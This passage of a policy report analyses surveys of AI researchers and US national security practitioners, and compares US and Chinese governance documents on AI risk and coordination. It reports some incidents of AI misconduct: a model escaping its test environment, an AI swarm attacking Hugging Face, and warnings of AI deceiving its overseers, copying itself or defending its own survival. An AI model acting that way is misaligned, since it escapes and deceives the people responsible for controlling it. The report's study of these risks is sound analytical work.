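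Distrust could also limit what a ministry learns. Company staff may report fewer AI incidents to a ministry if they suspect it wants to use the same knowledge for weapons, which would weaken any system governments have for warning each other. If the researchers who most dislike military work also decline to advise, the ministry will hear mainly from those comfortable with it and may overestimate how much experts agree with its plans.

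The effect might not be large. Researchers who say in a survey that they would threaten to resign may not do so, and a ministry needs only some of the field to cooperate. Researchers may also see testing models for dangerous behaviour as closer to logistics than to weapons, although Zhang and colleagues did not ask about it. And some promises, such as keeping AI out of a particular weapon, mean little unless the armed forces help make them. A civilian institute could test models and receive incident reports while the ministry handled weapons, which would fit researchers' preferences better than giving either body all the work.

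### Where experts and voters agree, and where they split

In October 2023, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked AI experts and American voters the same questions, and reported the results in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024). They emailed 8,000 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences and offered $50 for a ten-minute survey. Only 120 (1.5%) took part, and the team acknowledges that unusually worried or unusually relaxed researchers may have been more willing to respond. The team also surveyed 400 registered US voters and excluded four who failed every attention check.

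Experts and voters had to choose who should manage most risks from advanced AI: the companies developing it, national governments, or a combination of "international treaties, intergovernmental organizations, and non-governmental organizations". Both groups chose the international option most often. The paper describes its share as a plurality in one passage and as more than 50% in another. About 15% of experts and 26% of voters chose companies. If the international share was above 50% in both groups, fewer than 35% of experts and fewer than 24% of voters chose national governments.

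Voters were significantly warier of national governments than experts were. They were also more willing to leave the risks to companies, so their wariness doesn't mean they were more in favor of international management. The two groups are also hard to compare because the voters were all American, while the experts came from around the world. A researcher in Canada or Germany may have been thinking of a very different government.

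A bigger problem is that the international option combines things as different as treaties and non-governmental organisations. Governments negotiate treaties, carry them out and are bound by them, while a non-governmental organisation can only advise, publish and criticise. Someone who wanted governments to act together and someone who wanted to keep them out could both have chosen this option. The result is therefore weak evidence that experts want binding international law, though it is good evidence that few want companies in charge.

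On the pace of development the two groups parted. Voters were more inclined to slow AI down or pause it, and experts to keep the current pace or accelerate. A treaty on testing might therefore please both, while one that slowed development would probably be more popular with voters than with the people whose work it restricted. But few researchers want to go flat out. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reported from the UCL survey that four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29% agreed. (Rejecting top speed is a milder position than wanting a slowdown.)

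### Newer surveys, and the missing one from China

A larger American survey also found that experts distrusted companies, and it found similar distrust of government. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,013 experts living in the United States between August and October 2024. Of these, 53% had little or no confidence that the US government would regulate AI effectively, and 55% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use it responsibly. Yet 56% worried more that the government would do too little than that it would go too far. At least some experts must therefore have wanted more regulation from a government they doubted would regulate well, so low trust in an institution does not mean that people want it to stay out.

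Among university experts, 60% lacked confidence in companies, compared with 39% of experts who worked for companies, but the two groups had similar confidence in government. An official who consults mainly company researchers will therefore hear a more favourable view of self-regulation than university researchers would give. The published findings do not cover international bodies, and the experts answered before the 2024 US elections. The Next Web (2026) reported that 67% of the American public had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, up from 62% in 2024. Experts may have become more sceptical too.

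No survey published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked AI researchers in China whom they trust to manage the risks of AI. Zhang and colleagues had so few respondents working there that they dropped those respondents' ratings of the American and Chinese militaries. About 300 of the researchers in the UCL survey worked in China, but O'Donovan and colleagues do not report their answers separately. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying American and Chinese experts on the risks and the most promising remedies. It predicts contradictory answers and no clear majority at present, but perhaps some unexpected agreement between experts in the two countries.

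The closest substitute is China Brief's *Survey* (2024), which covered 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, China's two most prestigious, in April 2024. Of these students, 85.3% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI. When asked if AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, 60.7% disagreed and about 26% agreed. More opposed a six-month worldwide pause on large AI systems (43%) than supported one (35%).

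Those answers suggest that some of China's future researchers and officials see cooperation as necessary. But the students may not have answered candidly, because they gave their account names on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service, to be paid, and China Brief points out that support for regulation and for cooperation both match the government's own preferences. The question about regulation mentioned only the Chinese government, so it can't show whether the students would have preferred an international body. Individual academics have gone further in public. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who argued in 2025 for building trust with the United States to address existential risks. But MIRI is a campaign group that was looking for encouraging statements, so its collection can't show how common such views are.

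### Trusting a body and expecting states to obey it

None of these surveys asked researchers whether rival states would comply with an international body's decisions. Zhang and colleagues excluded the question by telling people to assume that each organisation already had the power to shape AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked who *should* manage the risks. A researcher could therefore think the UN well-meaning and want it in charge, but still expect the US and Chinese governments to ignore it.

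People who know AI well separate what they want from what they expect. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured slower development but were concerned about whether an international agreement was feasible. Similarly, the European policy experts in *Governing rapid technological change* thought that the domestic policies they found most desirable, such as giving citizens more of a say, were less likely to happen.

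*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (Brandt and Segal) reports a 2026 survey in which the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked foreign policy experts how the world will govern AI in 2035. More than 80% expected governance to be fragmented, and more than 70% thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. Respondents saw a deal between the United States and China as the most likely route to binding rules. Such a deal would depend on the two governments that AI researchers trusted little in 2019, and could leave out the international bodies those researchers preferred.

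Distrust of the other side may matter more to a deal than trust in whoever oversees it. In parallel surveys of the American and Chinese public, Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, found that people in each country trusted their own government most and the rival's least. Researchers may be less partisan, but the 2019 split between those educated in China and those educated in the United States suggests that they share some of this bias. People can also want both international oversight and national dominance. The Americans surveyed by Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, rated US dominance in AI as very important but preferred that multinational bodies and public-private partnerships govern it, and a real agreement might force them to choose between the two.

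Officials face that choice directly, but neither the 2019 survey nor the 2023 one was designed to question them. The Delphi panel held governments responsible for most risks but did not settle whether they should act alone or together, so it does not fill the gap. Official statements are a poor substitute for survey answers. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes a 2023 Chinese government initiative that supports UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI, but supporting discussions commits China to very little. American national security practitioners have expressed doubts about coordination, though this does not necessarily mean they disagree with researchers who trust the UN.

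## What US national security practitioners say about AI risk and international coordination

In mid-2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed 111 people with experience in US national security. Most wanted arms control for AI-enabled weapons and worried about the lack of international norms for military AI. Yet respondents rated international coordination as the least effective of the measures IST listed against catastrophic risk. The survey, by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, is the best available evidence on what people with government experience think about AI risk, although its respondents do not speak for the US government.

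### Who answered, and when

IST sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed questionnaires between 30 April and 15 July 2026. It recruited people through its professional contacts, asked them to suggest others, and offered each person $150 for 30 to 50 minutes of work. Sixteen answered in an interview.

Of the respondents, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Of those, 47% had worked in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department and 33% in the Executive Office of the President, which includes the National Security Council staff. Mauro (2026) reports in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, a co-author, said at the launch that such people had been very difficult to reach in the past.

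Current and former officials together make up 87% of respondents, and IST does not report the two groups' answers separately. The other 13% are outside experts.

The sample probably leans towards people who take AI risk seriously. The report acknowledges that the survey may overrepresent people who see AI as an important policy issue, and 85% of respondents already worked on AI's risks or opportunities. In the foreword, Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, write that the sample's size was meant to prevent bias in either direction, but a larger sample does not correct bias in who is invited.

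IST also had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. At the survey's launch, the institute's representative, Hamza Chaudhry, urged the United States to begin detailed talks with China. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions, but the connection may have affected who accepted the invitation, which is a reason for some caution about the most alarming results. The connection is much less likely to explain the poor rating of international coordination, because that rating does little to help a campaign for talks with China.

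The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Over the next few weeks, Anthropic reported three incidents of its own, and *Wired* reported that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had escaped from its test environment. The survey's lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, was sure that these events would have influenced the results. They would presumably have raised the estimates for loss of control, but their effect on views of international coordination is harder to guess. American and Chinese developers turned out to have the same problem, which is an argument for working together, but each country can also improve its testing on its own.

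### What practitioners fear

IST asked respondents to rank the three greatest threats from AI to US national security. Adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, made the top three for 72% of respondents, and automated disinformation did for 51%. Security flaws in AI systems and people gradually ceding agency to AI tied at 39%.

The 39% for ceding agency shows that many practitioners worry about more than enemies using AI. Much of their other worry is about their own institutions. When IST asked about military uses of AI, 62% put decisions moving too fast for human commanders among their top three concerns. Respondents to the nuclear weapons section feared a false warning more than sabotage. In written answers, some described a slow loss of oversight in which nobody fully knows what work AI has taken over or which human skills have faded. Others mentioned systems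 that behave unexpectedly because their objectives are wrong, which is closer to what AI safety researchers usually mean by misalignment.

These two ways of losing control call for different agreements. Governments can promise to keep a person in charge of certain weapons, and their armed forces can carry out that promise. But it would do little to stop a company's model from pursuing the wrong goals during training or testing.

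The median respondent put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33%. About a quarter of respondents said 15% or less, and about a quarter said 75% or more. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), misreports the median as "33% expected that scenario to occur". The typical respondent thought the scenario less likely than not, but at the launch Tkeshelashvili described respondents as very confident that it would happen.

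It is also unclear how bad an event respondents had in mind. The press release describes AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it", but the full report omits that condition when it describes the question. The swarm that attacked Hugging Face arguably already meets the full report's looser description, but it does not meet the press release's stricter one.

Most respondents did not expect a loss of control to cause mass death. IST defined a catastrophe as AI killing more than 10 million people, and 26% of respondents gave this at least a 10% chance before 2050. Only 40% gave it a chance of 5% or more, so the median estimate must have been below 5%. A majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. Many respondents therefore seem to think people could lose control of AI and still contain the damage.

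### The 61% at or above their own limit

IST then asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Thirty-five percent put the limit below 1%, while 26% would accept 5% or more, including 12% who would accept 20% or more. Another 24% were too uncertain to name a limit.

By comparing these limits with the same people's estimates of the risk, IST found that 61% put the risk at or above the level they considered acceptable. Only 56 people had given definite answers to both questions, so the percentages translate into small numbers:

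| Respondent's estimate of the risk | Share of the 56 | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher range than their limit | 45% | 25 |
| In the same range as their limit | 16% | 9 |
| In a lower range than their limit | 39% | 22 |

The 61% is therefore about 34 people, or 31% of the full sample. The nine people in the middle row chose the same range for the risk and for their limit, so they may not have thought the risk too high. Someone who chose "1% to under 5%" for both could have had in mind a risk of 1.5% and a limit of 4%. Only about 25 people clearly put the risk above their limit, which is fewer than half of the 56 and 23% of all respondents. The foreword's statement that "a majority of respondents" were at or above their limit is true only of those who answered both questions. The claim in an appendix heading that most experts put the risk above their limit is wrong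 even for that group.

The other 55 respondents may still have been concerned about the danger. Some may have thought it made no sense to weigh a chance of 10 million deaths against national advantage, or may have had no idea how likely such an event was.

The spread of limits on acceptable risk may matter more for policy than the 61%. Two officials could agree that the risk is 5% and still want opposite policies. If one would accept a 20% risk and the other less than 1%, better forecasts would not settle their disagreement.

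### Why practitioners want agreements but doubt coordination

The lack of norms for military AI concerned 66% of respondents, more than any other diplomatic or geopolitical risk on IST's list. More than half (54%) expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7% expected AI to reduce it. Most (61%) said the United States should pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, while 10% said it should not and 17% were uncertain. Of the 14 people who chose "other", most gave conditional support.

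Respondents also rated how effective various measures would be against catastrophic AI risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. According to the report's policy summary, 79% had confidence in testing and evaluating models, 74% in technical safeguards and 71% in operational governance, but only 44% in international coordination. The detailed findings, which count scores of 4 or 5, also put international coordination last but give lower figures for testing (74%) and technical safeguards (69%). The report does not explain these differences, though leaving out people who answered "unsure" could produce differences of about this size.

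These results can be consistent because IST's questions covered different things. The arms control question was about what the United States should try to do about weapons, while the effectiveness question was about catastrophic AI risk in general. A treaty might keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear missiles without making a company's next model safer.

People can also favour an attempt they expect to fail. A respondent who gave arms control talks a one-in-five chance of success might give coordination a low score for effectiveness but still support the talks, because talking is a small burden compared with a war. Several of those who answered "other" questioned whether anyone could design or enforce such agreements, and some wanted non-binding norms to come first.

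One advantage of testing is that a country can do it alone, while coordination depends on what rivals do. Coordination may also depend on testing. In written answers, respondents complained that the US government has no independent way to check what AI systems can do and no procedure for deciding how to respond to a warning sign. Such a government would have little reliable information to share with others and would struggle to check whether anyone was keeping an agreement. Someone who believes this could reasonably rank testing first and still want a treaty later.

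The apparent contradiction may also involve fairly few people. If the same respondents answered both questions, at least 17% (61 minus 44) favoured arms control without having much confidence in international coordination. The share could be as high as 56%, but the exact figure can't be worked out from the published totals. Not everyone outside the 44% thought coordination was useless. Answers to that question were more spread out than answers to any other, with sizeable shares at every point on the scale.

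Of the 42 practitioners who answered the nuclear section, 72% supported confidence-building measures for AI, such as telling other countries how AI is used in nuclear command, control and communications. Smaller majorities supported red lines on specific uses (62%) and using AI to help verify treaties (59%). Only 26% supported relying on informal norms alone. This suggests that their doubts are mainly about promises nobody can check, though 42 volunteers are a small group.

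The Council on Foreign Relations' survey suggests the same. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports that most respondents expected fragmented governance, but more than 70% thought a binding international treaty would make it more coherent. They thought an agreement would help but doubted that countries would reach one. IST did not ask its respondents why they gave coordination a low score. If they also doubted that countries would reach an agreement, better ways to verify compliance could raise their opinion of coordination. But if they think most of the danger comes from American companies and agencies, verification abroad would change their opinion little.

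Practitioners agreed much more about specific uses of AI. Asked which red lines they would propose to prevent escalation or large-scale harm, 96% said that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and 89% said that AI should not control nuclear command systems on its own. Fewer supported bans on AI starting military actions that could lead to conflict between states (70%), lethal autonomy without human authorization (56%), and AI in mass surveillance (52%). A government could adopt any of these rules by itself, so the figures don't measure support for a treaty.

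### How their answers compare with researchers'

No one has put IST's questions to a matching group of AI researchers. The closest comparisons are with the Delphi panel of specialists, the 2023 survey of AI authors, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues' small survey of experts:

| Subject | Practitioners (2026) | Researchers and specialists | Main difference between the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and misuse | 72% put adversarial misuse in their top three | 26.8% put weapons and cyberattacks in their top three (Saeri and colleagues, 2025) | Threats to US national security, against harm of any kind |
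| Disinformation | 51% in top three | 22.1% in top three (Saeri and colleagues, 2025) | As above |
| Extinction | Majority below 1%, within 50 years | Median of 5% for "extremely bad" outcomes, in the long run (Grace and colleagues, 2023) | Ranges to choose from, a shorter period and a narrower outcome |
| Speed | 32% lean towards safety, 38% balanced, 29% lean towards speed | 35% prefer slower progress, 27% the current pace, 39% faster (Grace and colleagues, 2023) | A trade-off with safety, against the pace that would make people most optimistic |
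| International action | 61% favour arms control for AI-enabled weapons | International option chosen most often for managing advanced AI (Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2023) | A specific policy, against a mixture of treaties and organisations |

The two groups rank the risks more similarly than their percentages suggest. Misuse of AI as a weapon came first in both surveys, chosen by 72% of practitioners and 26.8% of the Delphi panel, and disinformation came second for practitioners and third for the panel. IST's categories were also broader. The panel could choose "dangerous capabilities" (21.6%) separately from weapons and cyberattacks, so up to 48% of its members may have chosen at least one of the two, which would close almost half the gap. Similarly, up to 44% may have chosen disinformation or "loss of consensus reality", not far below the practitioners' 51%. The wording of IST's question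 probably explains much of the remaining difference, because people asked about threats to national security will naturally think of adversaries.

A real difference is more likely on power centralization, which the Delphi panel ranked second but which is not among the practitioners' four leading threats. Even this gap may be due to how the question was framed, since someone who fears that AI will concentrate power in a few companies, or in the US government itself, might not call that a threat to US national security.

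Practitioners also seem less worried than researchers about extinction. The sample probably has a larger share of worried people than the national security community as a whole, which makes its low estimates more striking. But IST offered ranges that included "below 1%", and question format can change such estimates greatly, so the evidence for a difference is suggestive at best.

The estimates of catastrophe are even harder to compare. IST set its threshold at ten times as many deaths as the Delphi study did, with no financial equivalent, and covered the period to 2050 rather than 2030. The higher threshold should lower IST's estimates, but the longer period should raise them, so the Delphi panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is almost no help in judging whether its members were more worried than IST's respondents.

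Practitioners put testing first among remedies for AI risk. The Delphi study did not ask about remedies, but its panel held governments responsible for addressing most of the risks. Many practitioners doubted that the US government was equipped to do this. They described senior officials who lacked technical knowledge and depended on AI companies for it, and one called the policy community "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". Several wanted more publicly funded research into AI's limitations. Researchers at universities and independent institutes could supply some of the knowledge these practitioners say is missing, because they understand the technology and do not sell it.

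Neither group has a clear majority for slowing down or speeding up. Shanahan and Reiner describe the practitioners' balance as "tilted toward caution", but the difference between 32% and 29% is only about three people.

AI researchers and national security practitioners both support limits on autonomous weapons. The researchers surveyed in 2019 considered treaties on these weapons important, and a majority of practitioners would draw a red line at AI that kills without human authorization. The two groups may differ more over who should oversee these limits. The researchers trusted the United Nations far more than the US military, while nearly half of the practitioners with government experience had served in the Defense Department. However, IST did not ask practitioners about trust in the UN.

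The IST survey and the Delphi study are not completely independent. Tkeshelashvili is also one of the Delphi study's many listed authors, a large number of whom were panel members. A core team of five other researchers ran the study, and one participant could hardly change the averages of a panel of 272. But the two surveys may have drawn on some of the same professional circles, so their agreement about misuse is slightly weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

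### Private views and written US policy

US defence policy puts much more weight on speed than the practitioners did. In its AI strategy of 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, declares that "Speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The department is to have the latest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. The strategy lists testing, evaluation and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, and sets up a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by law. IST's respondents considered testing the most effective protection against catastrophe, and only 2% of them wanted to "strongly prioritize speed".

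The Navy's own AI strategy repeats the Pentagon's judgement about speed and alignment, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military*, an analysis from the National Defense University, Annett argues that the emphasis on fast decisions tends to make multinational norms a lower priority. The practitioners were more worried about the lack of those norms than about any other diplomatic risk on IST's list.

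Still, the strategy is about how quickly the armed forces adopt AI, while IST asked about the speed of AI development in general, so the two are not direct opposites. Practitioners also shared some of the department's frustration. They most often named the speed of response to AI-driven threats as a gap in US defences (59%), and about a quarter of the written answers on what holds back military AI cited slow procurement. One respondent complained of "a culture that confuses caution with control". A practitioner could welcome faster procurement and still object to treating tests as obstacles.

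Official policy is closer to practitioners' views on nuclear weapons and on keeping AI from adversaries. In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a rule barring AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, much like the red line that 96% of respondents supported. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a government directive of 12 June that suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The directive fits practitioners' fear of misuse by adversaries and shows that the US government will restrict AI when it sees a security reason. But it applied to foreigners, and the United States could impose it without any international agreement.

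Autonomous weapons and surveillance are more contentious. Anthropic's contract negotiations with the Pentagon broke down in early 2026 over autonomous targeting and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon's strategy calls for contracts that allow "any lawful use" of AI, which leaves companies little room to set their own limits. In IST's survey, the red lines on lethal autonomy and mass surveillance had the least support, at 56% and 52%. Practitioners are therefore divided on the questions Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing over, although a narrow majority would side with Anthropic on the principle.

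The gap between private views and policy does not prove that serving officials disagree with their superiors. It may instead reflect ordinary disagreement between the staff of different administrations, since many respondents may have left government before the current administration and never supported its approach. IST could test this by publishing serving officials' answers separately, if there are enough of them to protect their anonymity.

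A Chinese negotiator would have to go by the written US policy. The practitioners' views matter more inside Washington, where, according to IST, its respondents write threat assessments and sit on the working groups that prepare decisions. Those still in government could give a president who wanted an agreement detailed options for one, but they cannot offer an agreement to another country themselves.

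### Surveys of officials and legislators elsewhere

Comparable surveys of officials are rare. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) identified only one earlier study of US policymakers' views on AI, a survey of 690 local officials that was mainly about adopting technologies such as self-driving cars and autonomous surgery. Local officials do not negotiate with China, so neither study can confirm IST's results on international coordination.

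Povaddo's *The Tipping Point Is Here* (2026) surveyed 301 people who work on public policy in the United States and Europe, including lawmakers, their staff, advocates and analysts. Among the Americans, 41% thought AI poses an existential threat to humanity, compared with 29% of the Europeans, and 92% wanted stronger regulation, compared with 70%. Povaddo suggests that Europeans may be calmer because the EU already has an AI law. If so, wanting more regulation partly reflects how little a country already has, and the American figure is a poor guide to how strict a law or treaty Americans would accept. The published results also combine lawmakers with advocates, who may have very different views.

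The British polling is old. YouGov questioned 108 members of Parliament for Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) and found that 44% were optimistic about AI, while only 23% felt they understood what it meant for society. The headline of UK Tech News' *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023) comes from the same poll. British legislators thus doubted their state's expertise three years before IST's respondents expressed similar doubts about the US government. Newer evidence from campaigns is weaker. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* describes a group that briefs British parliamentarians on extinction risk and asks them to publicly support binding regulation. Those who sign chose to do so after hearing one side's case, so their number cannot show what Parliament as a whole thinks.

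The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Global legislators call for AI guardrails* (2025) reports that about 200 members of parliament, parliamentary staff and experts met in Kuala Lumpur that November at a conference the Union co-organised. In a collective statement, members of parliament there voiced deep concern about AI developing without adequate safeguards. People who attend a conference on responsible AI probably already care about the subject, and the statement does not show what they would give up for those safeguards.

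In the World Economic Forum's risk survey, the 124 respondents from government and the 312 academics both saw economic confrontation between states and false information as leading risks for the next two years. Among all respondents, harm from AI ranked 30th of 33 risks over two years but fifth over ten years, so a government that plans only as far as the next election could easily postpone addressing it. The similar answers from government and academia are mild evidence against a deep divide between the two on global risks in general.

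None of these surveys reports the views of Chinese officials separately, and IST's respondents were all based in the United States. The main evidence of China's priorities is what its government has written and signed.

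## What US and Chinese government and company documents have in common

American and Chinese documents on AI name many of the same dangers, including weapons development, cyberattacks and systems that deceive the people in charge of them. Two studies, from 2024 and 2025, compared such documents and found similarities. But neither study shows which dangers officials would put first, and both governments have since replaced or revoked important documents. The two countries agree more about the dangers than about what companies must do to prevent them.

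### A collection of public statements

For *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Akash Wasil and Tim Durgin collected public statements about the most extreme risks. They began their Chinese search with 通用人工智能, the usual term for artificial general intelligence, and found further terms in the results, such as those for "existential risk" and "alignment". They favored statements by officials and by scholars at leading institutions that advise the government. In the United States, they looked mainly for statements by policymakers and testimony to Congress.

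In both the US and China, experts have warned about losing control of AI. Fang Binxing of Guangzhou University wrote in 2020 that AI systems might one day harm people to defend their own "right to survive". Yoshua Bengio told the US Senate in 2023 that loss of control could become possible within a few years if people gave an AI a goal that implied keeping itself running.

The officials they quote mostly gave milder warnings than the scientists. A Chinese standards committee told companies to be cautious about AI that can deceive people or copy itself. Four US senators warned that terrorists and foreign adversaries could misuse AI to develop weapons, and another group of senators wanted Congress to define AGI and work out how likely it was. Representative Don Beyer was an exception, arguing that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too large to ignore. In this small collection,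 scientists in both countries talked more about AI acting on its own, while officials talked more about misuse or needing to know more.

Wasil and Durgin also found two differences between the countries. Chinese rules on AI safety cover political content, which the American statements did not cover. Both governments wanted international work on testing, but not necessarily with each other. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called for a testing system "based on AI risk levels", with stricter management for riskier systems. An American bill from the same period proposed common standards among "like-minded countries", a phrase that probably excludes China.

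The collection cannot show how common these views are. Wasil and Durgin searched for statements acknowledging extreme risks, and say they did not try to describe the debate over whether such risks are plausible. Their search could have found the same few quotations whether 5% or 90% of Chinese officials feared losing control of AI.

The study's quotations don't allow a proper comparison of officials with outside experts. Of the 12 Chinese quotations, seven come from two official documents and five from scientists, with none from a company leader. The seven American ones include one from a company leader, Dario Amodei, and one from a scientist, Yoshua Bengio, who works in Canada. The study quotes joint texts separately, including the Bletchley Declaration, which both governments signed in 2023, and statements by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists.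 The quotations do refute the claim that nobody in authority in either country will discuss extreme risks in public. A Chinese official text had already mentioned self-replicating AI, so an American negotiator who wanted to raise the subject could have pointed to it.

### Sorting 44 documents by topic

For *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues analysed 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, in their original languages. They compared the texts using a classification scheme adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies run from Georgetown and Purdue universities.

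*Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, describes the original scheme, which has 77 labels, or codes, in five groups: the features of AI that make it risky, the harms that may follow, the strategies for dealing with them, the incentives to comply, and the sectors affected. For example, a law requiring an audit of hiring software for racial bias would get the code "bias" in the first group and "evaluation" in the third.

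An annotator reads the whole document, ignoring preambles and anything unrelated to AI, then decides whether each of the 77 codes applies anywhere in it, counting only what the text states or clearly implies. A second person then reads the document, checks the codes and discusses any disagreements with the first.

To test the method, Arnold and colleagues gave 21 documents to two separate pairs of annotators. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, agreement averaged 0.83 but fell as low as 0.43 for individual codes. The scheme is therefore reliable for most topics but less reliable for a few. The annotators were AGORA's own staff, so a different team using an adapted scheme might do better or worse.

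Siddiqui and colleagues used their version to look for shared concerns about risk and shared approaches to governance. They found overlap, which they graded as strong or moderate, on the transparency of algorithms, the reliability of AI systems, involving many kinds of people in governance, and using AI to improve safety. The specialists on the Delphi panel feared other dangers more. A government also gives up very little by endorsing reliable AI, since hardly anyone opposes it.

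A topic may seem to be missing on the American side only because the researchers read fewer American documents than Chinese ones. If each document had a 10% chance of mentioning a topic, the chance that at least one would mention it would be 96% with 30 documents but only 77% with 14. AGORA's risk codes also come from a framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and a scheme that starts from American categories will be better at finding American concerns in Chinese texts than Chinese concerns in American texts.

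More documents alone would not solve this. In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 950 documents from the archive, after comparing five models with six human reviewers. But most of those documents are in English and come from the US federal government, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*.

For comparing officials with outside experts, the most useful part of the project is its advice on who should discuss what. In an earlier version for policymakers, Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, divided the topics like this:

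| Who should talk | Suggested topics |
|---|---|
| The two governments | Testing models for dangerous capabilities, and keeping these out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups |
| Governments together with companies | Technical standards for reliability, robustness and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) |
| Companies, through industry groups | Content provenance, meaning ways to show where a picture or text came from |
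| Private citizens, in unofficial talks | Newer approaches to safety and governance |

The team left out topics it considered too sensitive for the two countries to discuss, so the list covers only subjects that looked both shared and safe to raise. It assigns tests for bioweapons knowledge, the subject that outside specialists worry about most, to governments. That makes sense because these tests involve state secrets, but the people in companies and institutes who run most of them would then depend on officials to share what they know.

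### One danger in four documents

By mid-2024, governments and companies in both the US and China had written about dangerous AI capabilities. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for its own models, and in October President Biden signed an executive order on AI. In February 2024 TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. That May, the Chinese AI developer Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others.

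| Document | Dangers named | What developers had to do |
|---|---|---|
| US government: Biden's order | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; powerful cyberattacks; evading human control by deception | Report test results for the most powerful models to the government |
| US company: Anthropic's policy (first version) | Catastrophic misuse; early signs of acting autonomously | Pause if the company's safeguards fell behind its models' abilities |
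| Chinese government: TC260's requirements | Malware; biological or chemical weapons; deceiving people; self-replication and self-modification | "Pay close attention" to long-term risks and be cautious |
| Chinese company: Zhipu's commitment | "Severe risks", which each company defines for itself | Hold back a model if it could not keep the risks below its own limits |

The two government texts name nearly the same dangers. Both list AI help with weapons and cyberattacks, which is misuse, and deception by the AI itself, which is a form of loss of control. The topics therefore overlap strongly, but the obligations were much further apart. American officials could check whether a company had submitted the required test results, but Chinese officials would have had trouble proving that a company had failed in its duty to pay close attention.

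Both companies went further in their documents than their governments did, by promising to hold back a model in some circumstances. But each company decided for itself whether those circumstances applied. Zhipu made its promise by signing a text written for an international summit, which is weaker evidence of its priorities than a policy it wrote for itself.

The line between government and company is harder to draw in China. The organisations that drafted the requirements included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Zhipu, Tsinghua University and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. If people in Chinese companies and universities help write official texts, some of the agreement between Chinese officials and outside experts results from that shared drafting. The experts may have persuaded the officials, or the companies may have gone along with what the officials wanted,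 and the finished text does not show which.

### What "safety" includes in China

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security". TC260 used "security" in its own English title for the document, while translators at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) mostly chose "safety" because the document is mainly about preventing accidents and unforeseen problems. Neither word would lead an American reader to expect the first risk the document lists.

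That list has 31 entries. The first eight are violations of "socialist core values", starting with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. The next nine are kinds of discrimination, for example by gender, age or belief, which many American policymakers would recognise as a concern. The next five are commercial violations, such as infringing copyright, followed by seven violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two cover inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields like medicine. None of the 31 mentions weapons or AI systems that escape human control.

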